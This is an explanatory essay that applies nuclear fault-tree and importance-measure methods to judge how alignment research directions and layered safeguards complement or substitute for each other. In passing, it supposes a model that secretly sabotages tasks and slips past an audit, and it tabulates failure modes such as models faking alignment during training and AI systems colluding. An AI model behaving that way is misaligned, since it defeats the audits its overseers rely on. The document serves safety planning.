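# Complementarity and joint importance among alignment research directions

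## What does it mean for research directions to be complements in a risk model?

Two research directions are complements when together they reduce risk by more than the sum of what each would achieve alone, and substitutes when together they reduce it by less. Alignment research, the effort to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems behave as their developers intend and to find out when they do not, includes several directions. Some researchers work on training methods that make harmful aims less likely to arise in a model. Some design alignment audits, which check a model for hidden or unintended behaviour. Others work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, and build tools that auditors can use.

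Audit design and interpretability tools are plausibly complements. Suppose a model has learned to sabotage one kind of task. An audit team examines exactly that kind of task, but its tools reveal nothing unusual, so the developer releases the model. A second developer facing the same problem has much better tools, which would quickly expose the sabotage on the right task, but its auditors examine flattery and leaks of private data instead, and the model is still released. Neither good audit design nor good interpretability improved safety alone, so someone who valued each by what it had achieved alone would conclude that neither is worth much.

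A quantitative risk model can show how wrong that conclusion is. The methods come mostly from nuclear engineering, where analysts have long had to decide which parts of a plant to examine first.

### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

The usual starting point is a fault tree, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes in a glossary of risk terms as a deductive logic diagram. The analyst starts with one undesired outcome, called the top event, and works backwards to the failures that could combine to cause it. Logic gates join the branches. The event above an AND gate occurs only if every event below it occurs, while the event above an OR gate occurs if any one of them does. The branches end in basic events, which the analyst does not break down further because, according to the NRC, the available failure data support no finer detail. Basic events can be human errors or the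 events that start an accident, as well as broken parts.

A cut set is a combination of basic events that is sufficient for the top event. It is minimal if removing any event makes it insufficient. The glossary gives the example of a reactor that loses its emergency cooling. Loss of grid power, failure of all the emergency diesel generators and a separate breakdown of the electric cooling pumps form a cut set, but not a minimal one. The pumps run on the generators, so they stop when the generators fail, even if the pumps themselves still work. The minimal cut set therefore contains only the loss of grid power and the failure of the generators.

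A model of AI risk can take the same form. Here is a very small one, with three basic events. Its numbers are invented, and chosen mainly so that the arithmetic stays easy; nobody should read them as estimates. The top event is a catastrophe. Event M is that the developer has produced a misaligned model, one with a hidden aim that would lead to the catastrophe, and its probability m is 0.1. Event A is that the audit does not examine the relevant behaviour, with probability a = 0.8. Event T is that the tools do not reveal that behaviour, with probability t = 0.8. The catastrophe needs M together with either A or T, so the minimal cut sets are {M, A} and {M, T}. If the three events are independent, the risk is

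R = m(a + t − at) = 0.1 × (0.8 + 0.8 − 0.64) = 0.096.

The formula subtracts the term at because A and T can occur together, and a plain sum would count that case twice. It also assumes that a developer whose audit exposes the hidden aim does not release the model.

The 0.096 can be divided into three cases by how the audit fails. The auditors may look in the wrong place when the tools would have worked (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.016), or look in the right place with tools that fail (also 0.016). They may also look in the wrong place when the tools would have failed anyway (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064). Two thirds of the risk therefore lies in this last case, where fixing only the audit plan or only the tools would not have prevented the catastrophe.

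### Four scores for a single event

Engineers score basic events with importance measures. In their review of the field, *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components*, Szajowski and Średnicka (2021) trace the idea to Birnbaum's work in the late 1960s; Fussell and Vesely followed in 1972. According to Rausand's lecture slides, *Component Importance*, the measures are used to rank components coarsely, find where improvement helps most, and decide which probabilities deserve better data. Each of the four common measures scores a single basic event while the probabilities of all other events stay at their present values.

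All four follow from one fact. With independent events, risk is a straight line in the probability of any one of them. Laitonen and Niemelä, in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, use this to put the measures on a common footing. Let p be the probability of the event in question, and write

R = kp + c.

The constant c is the risk that would remain if the event could not happen, and the slope k is what the event adds when it is certain. For event A the line is R = m(1 − t)a + mt = 0.02a + 0.08. For event M it is R = 0.96m, with no constant, because no catastrophe happens without a misaligned model. Now let R₀ be the risk when p is 0 and R₁ the risk when p is 1. The four measures and their values are then:

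| Measure | Formula | M | A | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) | (R − R₀) / R | 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Risk achievement worth (RAW) | R₁ / R | 10 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Risk reduction worth (RRW) | R / R₀ | undefined | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Birnbaum importance | R₁ − R₀ = k | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) is the fraction of risk that disappears if the event becomes impossible. Risk achievement worth (RAW) is the factor by which risk rises if the event is certain. Risk reduction worth (RRW) is the present risk divided by R₀, the risk that would remain if the event were impossible. RRW is undefined for M because R₀ is zero. Birnbaum importance is the rate at which risk changes with the event's probability p, which is the slope of the line when risk is linear in p.

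Rausand warns that the literature does not define these measures consistently, so readers who look them up elsewhere should check the formulas. For example, tutorial slides from the Electric Power Research Institute (2026) define FV, RAW and RRW as in the table, but define Birnbaum importance as the ratio of R₁ to R₀, while Rausand uses the difference.

The measures also overlap a good deal. FV equals Birnbaum importance times p, divided by R, and RRW equals 1/(1 − FV). Laitonen and Niemelä show that once p is known, FV almost exactly determines RAW, so reporting both adds little. Unsurprisingly, then, the rows of the table agree. M scores far higher than A and T on every measure, and its Birnbaum importance is 48 times theirs.

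Rausand's second interpretation of Birnbaum importance explains why A scores so low. Under this interpretation, an event's importance is the probability that everything else is in a state where that event decides the outcome. For A to decide the outcome, the model must be misaligned and the tools must be good enough to expose it, which has probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The probability a does not affect this result. Audit design and interpretability each score low because the other is poor.

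FV and RAW also depend on the other events because both are relative to total risk. Laitonen and Niemelä, of Finland's nuclear safety authority, demonstrate this with a pipe that runs through one valve and one pump. When they add a second valve and pump in parallel, the probability of system failure falls from about 1 in 100 to about 2 in 100,000. The pipe itself is unchanged, but its FV rises from 0.001 to 0.47 because it now accounts for nearly half of a far smaller risk. Its Birnbaum importance stays at 1. A single-event score therefore partly reflects the other events, and it goes out of date when they change.

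### Two versions of Fussell-Vesely

FV needs extra caution because it has a second definition. Karanta's *Importance measures for the dynamic flowgraph methodology* defines it as the probability that a minimal cut set containing the event has occurred, given that the system has failed. For event A, the only such set is {M, A}, which has probability 0.08, so this definition gives 0.08/0.096 = 0.833, five times the 0.167 in the table.

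Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2024), in *Importance Assessment in PSA with Advanced Calculation Approaches*, trace the gap to the overlap between cut sets. The two versions of FV coincide under the rare-event approximation, which adds up the probabilities of the cut sets and ignores their overlap. When basic events have probabilities of one in a thousand or less, the overlap is usually tiny and the choice of definition hardly matters. The invented probabilities here are much larger, so the approximation would put the risk at 0.16 instead of 0.096. It would also put both versions of FV for A at 0.5, which is wrong under either exact definition.

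The two versions differ only in the state where A and T both occur. The cut-set version credits A with that 0.064 because {M, A} occurred, while the set-to-zero version does not, because the catastrophe would have happened through T anyway. Bäckström and colleagues make the same point with a system that fails when any two of its three components fail. If all three have failed, repairing one changes nothing. They conclude that priorities should be based on the set-to-zero version, which they call fractional contribution. The three researchers work for a company that sells software for this kind of calculation, but their argument doesn't depend on that. It also applies to research, where a funder wants to know how much risk would go away. The cut-set version suits the task of working out, after a failure, which component probably contributed to it, and Szajowski and Średnicka place Fussell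 and Vesely's original work in that setting. From here on, FV means the set-to-zero version.

Event A is present in 0.833 of the risk, but eliminating A alone would remove only 0.167 of it. The first figure is still useful alongside the second, because a gap this wide is a sign that some other event needs attention at the same time.

### From research directions to event probabilities

FV and RAW set a probability to 0 or 1, but research rarely changes a probability that much. Rausand describes a more modest quantity, the credible improvement potential, which is the gain from improving a component from its present reliability to a level that the state of the art allows. An analyst can model a research direction in the same way, by deciding which basic events the work would affect, giving each the probability it would have if the work succeeded, and recomputing the risk. The fall in risk is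 the direction's value, v.

A direction can change the probability of more than one event. Interpretability work that also showed auditors where to look would lower a as well as t. The new probabilities are the weak point of the procedure because they are judgments, and two careful people could well enter different ones. A nuclear analyst can consult failure records for valves and pumps, but nobody has a record of how completed research directions changed the probability of catastrophe. The model is useful for deriving the consequences of these judgments, which is easy to get wrong informally.

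In the three-event example, training work halves m to 0.05, audit design cuts a to 0.2, and interpretability cuts t to 0.2. For simplicity each direction changes one event, and changes it by the same amount whatever else goes on. The letters M, A and T can then also stand for the directions that act on those events. There are eight possible combinations:

| Directions pursued | m | a | t | Risk R | Reduction v |
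|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.096 | 0 |
| M | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.084 | 0.012 |
| T | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.084 | 0.012 |
| M and A | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.042 | 0.054 |
| M and T | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.042 | 0.054 |
| A and T | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.036 | 0.060 |
| M, A and T | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.018 | 0.078 |

### Complements, substitutes and interaction

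For any two directions X and Y, the interaction is the joint reduction in risk minus the sum of the separate reductions:

interaction = v(X and Y) − v(X) − v(Y).

Research directions are complements if their joint value is greater than the sum of their separate values, and substitutes if it is less. If the two are equal, assessing the directions one at a time does no harm.

The idea comes from economics. In the 1890s, Francis Edgeworth treated two goods as complements when having more of one raises the extra satisfaction a consumer gets from more of the other. Suppose a buyer would pay $5 for an apple, $7 for a loaf of bread and $15 for both. Subtracting the two separate prices from the joint price leaves an interaction of $3, so the goods are complements for that buyer. If the buyer would pay only $9 for both, they are substitutes. Around 1990, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts applied the idea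 to how firms organise production. Two practices are complements if doing more of one raises the return on doing more of the other, so a firm that adopts just one may gain very little. *A Study of Interactions in the Risk Assessment of Complex Engineering Systems* (Borgonovo and Smith, 2011) applies the same subtraction to risk models.

For audit design and interpretability the interaction is 0.060 − 0.012 − 0.012 = 0.036. They are complements, and strong ones, since the interaction makes up 60% of what they achieve together. The three failure states explain why. Audit design alone shrinks the state in which both things go wrong from 0.064 to 0.016. Most of that probability does not become safety, however. It moves into the state where auditors look in the right place and the tools show nothing, which grows from 0.016 to 0.064. The catastrophe has mostly changed its route. If interpretability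 has already cut t to 0.2, that route is much narrower, and audit design then removes 0.048 instead of 0.012. The work on audits is identical in the two cases and its value differs by a factor of four. (Whether interpretability tools help real auditors to anything like this extent is a matter for experiments, not for invented numbers.)

Training and audit design, by contrast, are weak substitutes, with an interaction of 0.054 − 0.048 − 0.012 = −0.006. When training halves the probability of a misaligned model, a better audit is half as likely to have one to catch, so the reduction from the audit falls from 0.012 to 0.006. The sign of a pair's interaction depends on how its events are arranged in the tree.

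Single-event measures cannot detect interactions because they hold every other event fixed. Borgonovo and Smith regard this as the main drawback of all methods that vary one factor at a time. Measuring every interaction can take much more computation, since a model with n factors has 2ⁿ − 1 individual and interaction terms, or seven for three events and more than a million for 20. But Borgonovo and Smith prove that interactions become negligible as the changes become small, and they suggest finding the size of change at which interactions begin to affect a decision.

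In the three-event example, the interaction accounts for a larger share of the joint reduction when the changes in a and t are larger. If a and t each fall by only 0.01, the separate reductions are 0.0002 each and the joint reduction is 0.00041, so the interaction is about 2% of the total. Someone planning small improvements could safely go by Birnbaum importance. When a and t each fall by 0.6, the share is the 60% found above. People usually fund a research direction in the hope of a large change, which is where one-at-a-time scores are least reliable. Borgonovo and Smith found the same problem when they tested their method on a risk model that NASA used to plan a lunar mission. Managers who left interactions out could concentrate on the wrong components.

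The three-event example contains an error of that kind. A and T are minor events by every score in the first table, and their FV values sum to only 0.333, a third of M's. But audit design and interpretability together remove 0.060 of risk, more than the 0.048 that training removes. A and T would also match M if they were scored as a group under complete success, because the risk is zero when a and t are both zero, just as it is when m is zero. In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2000) similarly warned the US nuclear regulator that the members of a group may each look insignificant individually when the group is significant.

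The lead that audit design and interpretability together have over training depends on the invented effect sizes. Training work that cut m by more than 62.5%, to below 0.0375, would remove more risk than the pair does, but the interaction between audit design and interpretability would still be 0.036.

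## Which structures make directions complements, and which make them substitutes?

The sign of an interaction depends on how the fault tree connects the two events, so an analyst can often work it out before anyone has estimated what the research would achieve. Reliability engineers measure the tree's part in an interaction with joint reliability importance (JRI). Hagstrom proposed this measure, and Hong and Lie did so independently, according to Chang and Chen's *Joint Structural Importance in Consecutive-k Systems*.

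### Joint importance as a second derivative

Engineers in this field usually work with success rather than failure. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that components 1 and 2 work, and let h be the reliability of the system, which is the probability that the whole system works. In a model of research directions, a component "works" when the corresponding basic event does not occur. JRI is the mixed second derivative

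JRI = ∂²h / ∂p₁∂p₂.

The derivative of system reliability with respect to p₁ is the Birnbaum importance of component 1. Differentiating this importance with respect to p₂ gives the rate at which it changes as component 2 becomes more reliable.

Nobody needs calculus to compute it. The Birnbaum importance of component 1 is the system's reliability with component 1 working minus its reliability with component 1 failed. If the components are independent, that difference is itself a straight line in p₂, so its value at p₂ = 1 minus its value at p₂ = 0 gives the second derivative:

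JRI = [h(1,1) − h(0,1)] − [h(1,0) − h(0,0)] = h(1,1) − h(1,0) − h(0,1) + h(0,0).

Here h(1,0) is the system's reliability when component 1 works and component 2 has failed, with every other component at its present probability of working. The left bracket is how much component 1 adds to the system's reliability when component 2 works, and the right bracket is how much it adds when component 2 has failed. If the difference is positive, each component adds more when the other works. Hagstrom called such components complements, and called them substitutes when the difference is negative, according to *Marginal and joint reliability importance based on survival signature* (Eryilmaz, Coolen and Coolen-Maturi, 2017). Armstrong (1995) showed in *Joint Reliability-Importance of Components* that the sign has the same meaning when failures are statistically dependent.

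Medical trials of two treatments use a similar combination of four terms. One group gets both treatments, one gets neither, and the other two each get a different one. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* defines the interaction between the treatments by adding and subtracting the four groups' response rates in the same way. An experiment on auditors could use the same four groups, with a better audit plan and better tools as the two treatments.

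Writing the quantity for risk instead of reliability reverses its sign. Risk is R = 1 − h, and each event has probability x = 1 − p. Replacing p₁ and p₂ by x₁ and x₂ changes the sign twice, which has no effect, but replacing h by R changes it once more. So

∂²R / ∂x₁∂x₂ = −JRI,

and complements have a negative derivative in the risk form. Hong and Lie (1993), in *Joint reliability-importance of two edges in an undirected network*, introduced a failure version alongside JRI and called it joint failure importance. The direction is easy to lose track of. Chang and Chen describe JRI as the change in one component's importance when the other deteriorates from working to failed, but their formula gives the change when the other goes from failed to working. Below, "joint importance" means the risk form and J stands for it, so a negative J means complements.

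J also gives the size of the interaction once the effects are known. With independent events, R contains a constant, a term in x₁, a term in x₂ and a term in x₁x₂, whose coefficient is J. When an analyst subtracts the two separate reductions from the joint one, everything cancels except that last term. If research lowers x₁ by d₁ and x₂ by d₂, then

interaction = −J × d₁ × d₂.

The formula is exact, however large the changes are. Borgonovo's *The Reliability Importance of Components and Prime Implicants* proves the more general result that the reliability function of any such system has an expansion with finitely many terms. Interactions fade when changes are small because d₁ × d₂ shrinks much faster than either factor.

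### One failure is enough, or every failure is needed

When an OR gate joins two basic events, the risk is x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. The coefficient of the last term is −1, so J = −1 and repairs are complements. Repairing component 1 prevents the top event only if component 2 has not also failed, so work on component 2 makes repairing component 1 more likely to help.

With an AND gate, the risk is x₁x₂, J = +1, and repairs are substitutes. Repairing component 1 helps only when component 2 has failed, and work on component 2 makes that failure rarer.

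Engineers call the OR case a series system, like the links of a chain, and the AND case a parallel system. For n independent components that each work with probability p, Chang and Chen give the JRI of any pair as p^(n − 2) in series and −[(1 − p)^(n − 2)] in parallel. With two components these are 1 and −1, as above. In a series system of ten components that each work half the time, the JRI of a pair is only about 0.004, because at least one of the other eight will almost certainly fail. Two directions in such a system are still complements, but improving both achieves very little unless somebody also improves the rest.

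The three-event example contains both gates. Its risk is R = m(a + t − at). For A and T, the coefficient of at is −m, so J = −0.1. Audit design and interpretability each lower a probability by 0.6, so the interaction is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036, which matches the extra reduction in the table of combinations. For M and A, the coefficient of ma is 1 − t, so J = 0.2. Training lowers m by 0.05 and audit design lowers a by 0.6, so the shortfall is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.006, which also matches the table. If the tools were useless (t = 1), training and audit design would not interact, because audit design would achieve nothing.

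An analyst can also treat a whole branch of the tree as one event. *Computation of joint reliability importance of two gate events* extends JRI to pairs of such branches and shows that the calculation is harder when a basic event appears in both. In the three-event example, the branch that combines A and T does not contain M, so the calculation is simple. Let g = a + t − at be the probability that the audit fails through A, T or both. Then R = mg, a plain AND gate with J = 1. Audit design and interpretability together reduce g from 0.96 to 0.36, so combining this package with training reduces R by 1 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.030 less than the sum of their separate reductions. This shortfall is five times the one between training and audit design alone, which makes the full package a much closer substitute for training than audit design is by itself.

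Substitutes can still be worth pursuing together. Borgonovo stresses that JRI measures only what remains after the separate effects, not the pair's overall importance. Training and audit design are substitutes, yet together they reduce risk by 0.054, close to the 0.060 for the complements A and T.

The OR case has a counterpart in economics, Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, production takes many tasks, and the quality of each multiplies the value of all the others, so one badly done task can ruin the whole product. The reliability of a series system is likewise found by multiplying the reliabilities of its parts. Kremer's main conclusion is that workers of similar skill end up working together, because a skilled worker adds the most when their colleagues are also skilled.

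The same reasoning applies to where to put research effort. Suppose two developers each face the risk of 0.096, and two teams can each help only one developer, one team by improving audit design and the other by improving the tools. If both teams go to the same developer, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.036 + 0.096 = 0.132. If they split up, it is 0.084 + 0.084 = 0.168. Splitting up is worse by 0.036, which is the interaction again. The argument applies more to people's time than to published methods, since both developers can read the same paper.

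### A third event can reverse the sign

In the three-event example, J is −m for one pair and 1 − t for the other. As long as m and t are probabilities, the sign of J is fixed for each pair, but in other structures it can change.

Suppose that three reviewers check a misaligned model independently, and the developer releases it if at least two of them find nothing wrong. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the probabilities that each reviewer misses the problem. The probability of release is

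x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − 2x₁x₂x₃.

The last term is there because the three products each include the case where all three reviewers miss the problem, and it should count once. (*Component Importance Based on Dependence Measures* (2016) gives the reliability of a system that needs two working components out of three, and it has the same form.) The joint importance of reviewers 1 and 2 is the coefficient of x₁x₂:

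J = 1 − 2x₃.

If x₃ is below one half, J is positive, and better training for reviewer 1 and better training for reviewer 2 are substitutes. If x₃ is above one half, J is negative and they are complements. If x₃ is exactly one half, they do not interact.

When reviewer 3 catches the problem, the structure acts as an AND gate, because the developer releases the model only if both other reviewers miss it. When reviewer 3 misses the problem, the structure acts as an OR gate, because one more miss is enough for release. J is the average of +1 and −1, weighted by how often each case arises. Suppose training cuts the miss rates of reviewers 1 and 2 from 40% to 10% each. If reviewer 3 misses 10% of problems, training both reviewers reduces the chance of release by 0.072 less than the sum of the reductions from training each alone. If reviewer 3 misses 90%, the joint reduction is 0.072 more than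 that sum.

Chang and Chen prove a similar reversal outside voting, for components in a line where the system fails once enough neighbours in a row have failed. In the smallest case, with four components and failure when any two neighbours fail, the middle two are complements if every component works less than half the time and substitutes if each works more than half the time. For systems that need k working components out of n, Hong, Koo and Lie (2002) locate the point where the sign of joint importance changes in *Joint reliability importance of k-out-of-n systems*.

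So two research directions may be complements only temporarily. While the third reviewer performs poorly, a funder has good reason to back work on the other two together. Once the third reviewer improves, those two projects begin to duplicate each other, even though neither has changed.

### Differences and ratios

So far we have measured interaction as a difference between amounts of risk. Epidemiologists, who study how several exposures combine to cause disease, have argued for decades about whether to compare differences or ratios, and the choice can change the conclusion.

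*A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) illustrates this with lung cancer risks. The risk was 0.0011 for people who neither smoked nor had been exposed to asbestos, 0.0067 with asbestos alone, 0.0095 with smoking alone and 0.0450 with both. On the additive scale, the two exposures together raise the risk by 0.0439, far more than the 0.0140 obtained by adding their separate effects, so the interaction is positive. On the ratio scale, asbestos multiplies the risk by about 6 and smoking by nearly 9. Their combined effect would be a factor of about 53 if there were no interaction, but the actual factor is 41, so the interaction is negative. The paper adds that two exposures which both have an effect must interact on at least one of the scales, so it is not very informative to say only that two things interact.

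In the three-event example, the ratio scale measures each direction by the fraction of the original risk it leaves. If two directions do not interact on this scale, the fraction left after both is the product of their separate fractions.

| Pair | Left by each alone | Product | Left by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and audit design | 50% and 87.5% | 43.75% | 43.75% |
| Audit design and interpretability | 87.5% and 87.5% | 76.6% | 37.5% |

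Training does not interact with audit design or interpretability on this scale. Risk is proportional to m, so halving m halves the risk whatever else anyone does. Audit design and interpretability are complements on both scales, since together they leave about half the risk that multiplying their separate effects would predict.

Two directions that are neutral on the ratio scale will always look like substitutes on the additive one. If they leave fractions f and g of the risk R, the joint reduction is smaller than the sum of the separate reductions by R(1 − f)(1 − g), which for training and audit design is 0.096 × 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.006. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* (2020) proves that harmful exposures whose effects multiply add more risk together than the sum of what they add separately. The same algebra produces this extra harm from two exposures and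 the shortfall from two protections, so readers who borrow results from epidemiology should check the sign here too.

The additive scale is the right one for deciding where to spend money or effort. VanderWeele and Knol give the example of a drug with only 100 doses, which raises the chance of a cure from 2% to 5% in one group and from 4% to 9% in another. The doses would cure three extra people in the first group and five in the second, even though the ratio is larger in the first (2.5 against 2.25). Most epidemiologists seem to have accepted this by 2007. *Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction as a departure from additivity* (2023) quotes the STROBE statement, a reporting guideline for observational studies, which reports a consensus that absolute risks suit public health and clinical decisions better.

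An audit team may have time for only one of two developers, one that has done the training work and one that has not. Redesigning the audit would remove 12.5% of the risk at either. In absolute terms, though, it would reduce the risk by 0.006 at the developer that has done the training work and by 0.012 at the one that has not, so the team should choose the second.

The ratio scale is useful for carrying a result from one setting to another. Nobody knows how common misalignment is (m), but in this model audit design removes an eighth of the risk whether m is 0.1 or 0.001. Using that proportion to decide how to spend money still requires a guess at m. Guidelines in epidemiology suggest reporting both scales, according to *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors Using Relative Risk Reduction*, which seems sensible for research directions too. Finding the set of directions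 that leaves the least risk doesn't require choosing a scale, because the same set has the lowest risk on both.

### Are layered safeguards complementary?

One safeguard can catch what another misses without making the other more valuable. People often call layered safeguards complementary, but they usually mean this kind of coverage.

Two filters might each stop half of the harmful requests sent to a model, with a request succeeding only if it passes both. If they stop the same half, the second filter adds nothing, and the interaction is −50 percentage points. If they stop different halves, together they stop every request, which is much better, but the interaction is zero because each filter removes 50 points of risk with or without the other. For a single request, different coverage can therefore make the filters neutral instead of substitutes, but it can't make them complements, because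 two filters can never stop more requests than the sum of what each stops alone.

The answer changes if an attacker can send requests of both kinds and needs only one success. Either filter alone is useless, because the attacker gets through by the other route, but both together give complete protection. The filters catch the same requests as before, but they are now complements because the top event has changed from "this request succeeds" to "some request succeeds", with an OR gate joining the two routes.

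Dewan and Jain prove a general version of this in *Joint reliability importance of series-parallel systems*. They study systems made of stages that must all work, where some stages have backup components in parallel. Two components are substitutes only if they back each other up within the same stage; otherwise, their JRI is zero or positive. For safeguards, a stage corresponds to one route to harm. Layers are substitutes if they block the same route and complements if they block different routes, provided that any open route is enough for the catastrophe.

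Repeated attempts can make even layers on the same route complements. Suppose that each of two filters misses 20% of requests at random and that an attacker tries ten times. One filter lowers the attacker's chance of at least one success from 100% to 89%, or by 11 points. Both filters together miss only 4% of requests and lower the chance to 34%, or by 66 points, which is about three times the sum of the separate reductions. For a single attempt the same filters are substitutes, because each alone lowers the chance by 80 points and both together lower it by only 96. The ten-attempt figures assume that the filters miss independently of each other and that each try is a fresh draw, so they don't apply if the attacker finds a phrasing that both filters always miss and needs only one try.

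## How do shared causes of failure change the joint value of safeguards?

Two filters trained on the same examples of harmful requests tend to miss the same phrasings. Their failures are dependent, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by the other more likely. The formula interaction = −J × d₁ × d₂ omits this dependence because it comes from a risk model that multiplies the probabilities of separate failures. Eryilmaz and colleagues suspect that engineers often assume independence for mathematical convenience. Their example is generating units in a power system, which become dependent when they all face the same environmental stress. Components can also become dependent when they share a load or when one failure affects how the others work.

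### A shared cause in numbers

Suppose that harm occurs only if two safeguards both fail, and that each fails with probability 0.1. If they fail independently, the risk is 0.01. Now suppose that 0.02 of each safeguard's 0.1 comes from a single shared cause, such as a type of behaviour that nobody thought of when designing either safeguard. The remaining 0.08 is separate. Both safeguards fail if the shared cause occurs, or if the two separate failures happen to coincide:

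risk ≈ 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0264.

The sum is slightly too high because it double-counts the rare case where both happen. The exact figure is 0.0263. Each safeguard is about as reliable as before, and four fifths of its failures are still independent of the other's, but the risk is more than two and a half times what it would be if all failures were independent. The shared cause accounts for three quarters of that risk.

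| Work done | Risk afterwards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Halve one safeguard's separate failures | 0.0232 | 0.0032 |
| Halve both safeguards' separate failures | 0.0216 | 0.0048 |
| Eliminate both safeguards' separate failures | 0.0200 | 0.0064 |
| Halve the shared cause | 0.0164 | 0.0100 |

Halving the shared cause achieves about three times as much as halving one safeguard's separate failures, and more than eliminating all the separate failures of both. If the shared cause were smaller but each safeguard still failed 10% of the time, halving the shared cause would achieve more than halving one safeguard's separate failures as long as the shared cause accounted for more than about 8% of each safeguard's failures.

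An analyst who can name the shared cause should add it to the fault tree as its own basic event, joined by an OR gate to the AND gate that combines the two separate failures. All the events are then independent again, and the earlier formulas apply. The separate failures are substitutes, as in any AND structure. The shared cause and either separate failure are complements, but only weakly, since halving both probabilities gives an interaction of only 0.00003.

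Correlation between failures can lower risk as well as raise it. In the three-event example, the audit fails if either the audit plan or the tools are bad. If the same mistake often causes both problems, so that they occur together with probability 0.70 instead of 0.64, the risk falls from 0.096 to 0.090 because the failures overlap more. But eliminating audit-plan failures alone would then reduce risk by 0.010 instead of 0.016, since the tools would more often have failed anyway.

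### Joint importance without independence

An analyst often knows that two failures tend to occur together but not why. Hong and Lie defined joint reliability importance only for independent components. Armstrong dropped that restriction in 1995 and showed that similar results hold, although covariance terms can enter the formula and make it harder to calculate. The covariance of two failures is the probability that both occur minus the product of their separate probabilities. For the two safeguards it is 0.0264 − 0.01 = 0.0164, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.18.

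The general definition keeps the four terms of the independent case but makes each a conditional probability, such as the probability that the system works given that component 1 works and component 2 has failed. With only two safeguards joined by an AND gate, their states fully determine the outcome, so J is +1 regardless of how they are correlated. When a third component also affects the outcome, dependence between components can change J substantially.

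The three reviewers, any two of whom can release a model by missing its problem, had J = 1 − 2x₃, where x₃ is the third reviewer's miss rate. Suppose that a quarter of all problems are invisible to every reviewer, and that each reviewer independently misses 40% of the rest. Reviewer 3 then misses 55% overall, which would give J = −0.1 and make better training for the other two complementary. But reviewer 3's vote decides the outcome only when the other two disagree, which means one of them has seen the problem. Reviewer 3 misses 40% of these visible problems, so the correct value is J = 1 − 0.8 = +0.2, and the two training projects are substitutes. Armstrong concluded that engineers can still use the sign of J as a design heuristic when failures are dependent, but they have to calculate it from the right probabilities.

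Halving the first safeguard's separate failures lowers its failure probability by 0.04, but it lowers the probability that both safeguards fail by only 0.0032. Conditional probabilities can lead to an overestimate of this reduction. When the first safeguard fails, the second has also failed with probability 0.0264/0.1 = 0.264, and multiplying this by 0.04 gives about 0.0106. This figure is too high because a failed safeguard is partly evidence that the shared cause has occurred, and repairing the safeguard's own faults doesn't affect that cause.

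### Which alignment techniques fail together?

Developers increasingly describe their approach to safety as defence in depth, meaning that several imperfect protections back each other up. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask whether alignment techniques differ enough for this to work. Ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 leave a risk of one in ten billion if their failures are independent. If the failures are perfectly correlated, nine of the ten techniques add nothing and the risk is 0.1, which is ten times the risk from a single technique that fails with probability 0.01.

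Even a modest shared cause of failure makes the first of those figures far too low. If 0.02 of each technique's failure probability comes from a cause that makes them all fail together, three techniques leave a risk of about 0.0205 and ten leave about 0.02. The risk with ten is 200 million times what it would be if failures were independent, and the last seven techniques barely reduce it.

Dung and Mai examine seven techniques. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that human raters prefer. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces or supplements the raters with a model that applies written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation (W2S), a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model in the hope that it will outperform the supervisor. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In iterated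 distillation and amplification (IDA), a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems, uses the combined result to train a stronger one, and repeats the process. Representation engineering finds and changes the activity inside a model that corresponds to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but does not pursue goals.

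A failure mode, in their sense, is a condition under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. They assess each technique against seven of them:

| Failure mode | Techniques affected | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers cannot or will not bear the cost of safety | IDA, Scientist AI | Debate |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, W2S, debate | Scientist AI |
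| Models pretend to be aligned from early in training | RLHF, RLAIF, W2S, representation engineering | None |
| AI systems collude with each other | RLAIF, W2S, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes broad misbehaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, W2S, debate | None |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | RLHF, RLAIF, W2S, debate | None |
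| Alignment training generalises in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | None |

RLHF, RLAIF and W2S are the cheapest to use with current models, but they share five failure modes. RLAIF and W2S have the same six failure modes. Dung and Mai attribute most of this overlap to the training process that all three build on, in which a model first learns from a huge body of text and developers then adjust its behaviour. Debate and representation engineering share only one failure mode, dangerous generalisation. Dung and Mai therefore recommend much more work on combining them, though nobody has yet shown that debate works in a state-of-the-art general system. IDA and Scientist AI have few failure modes but would be expensive, so Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects may be better placed to develop them than companies racing one another.

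Their general advice is to favour techniques whose failures are not highly correlated with those of the leading techniques, often even over more reliable ones. In the two-safeguard example, the less reliable second safeguard is the better addition if it fails independently of the first. A second safeguard that fails 10% of the time, including the 0.02 probability of a shared failure, leaves a risk of 0.0264, while one that fails 20% of the time but independently leaves 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.

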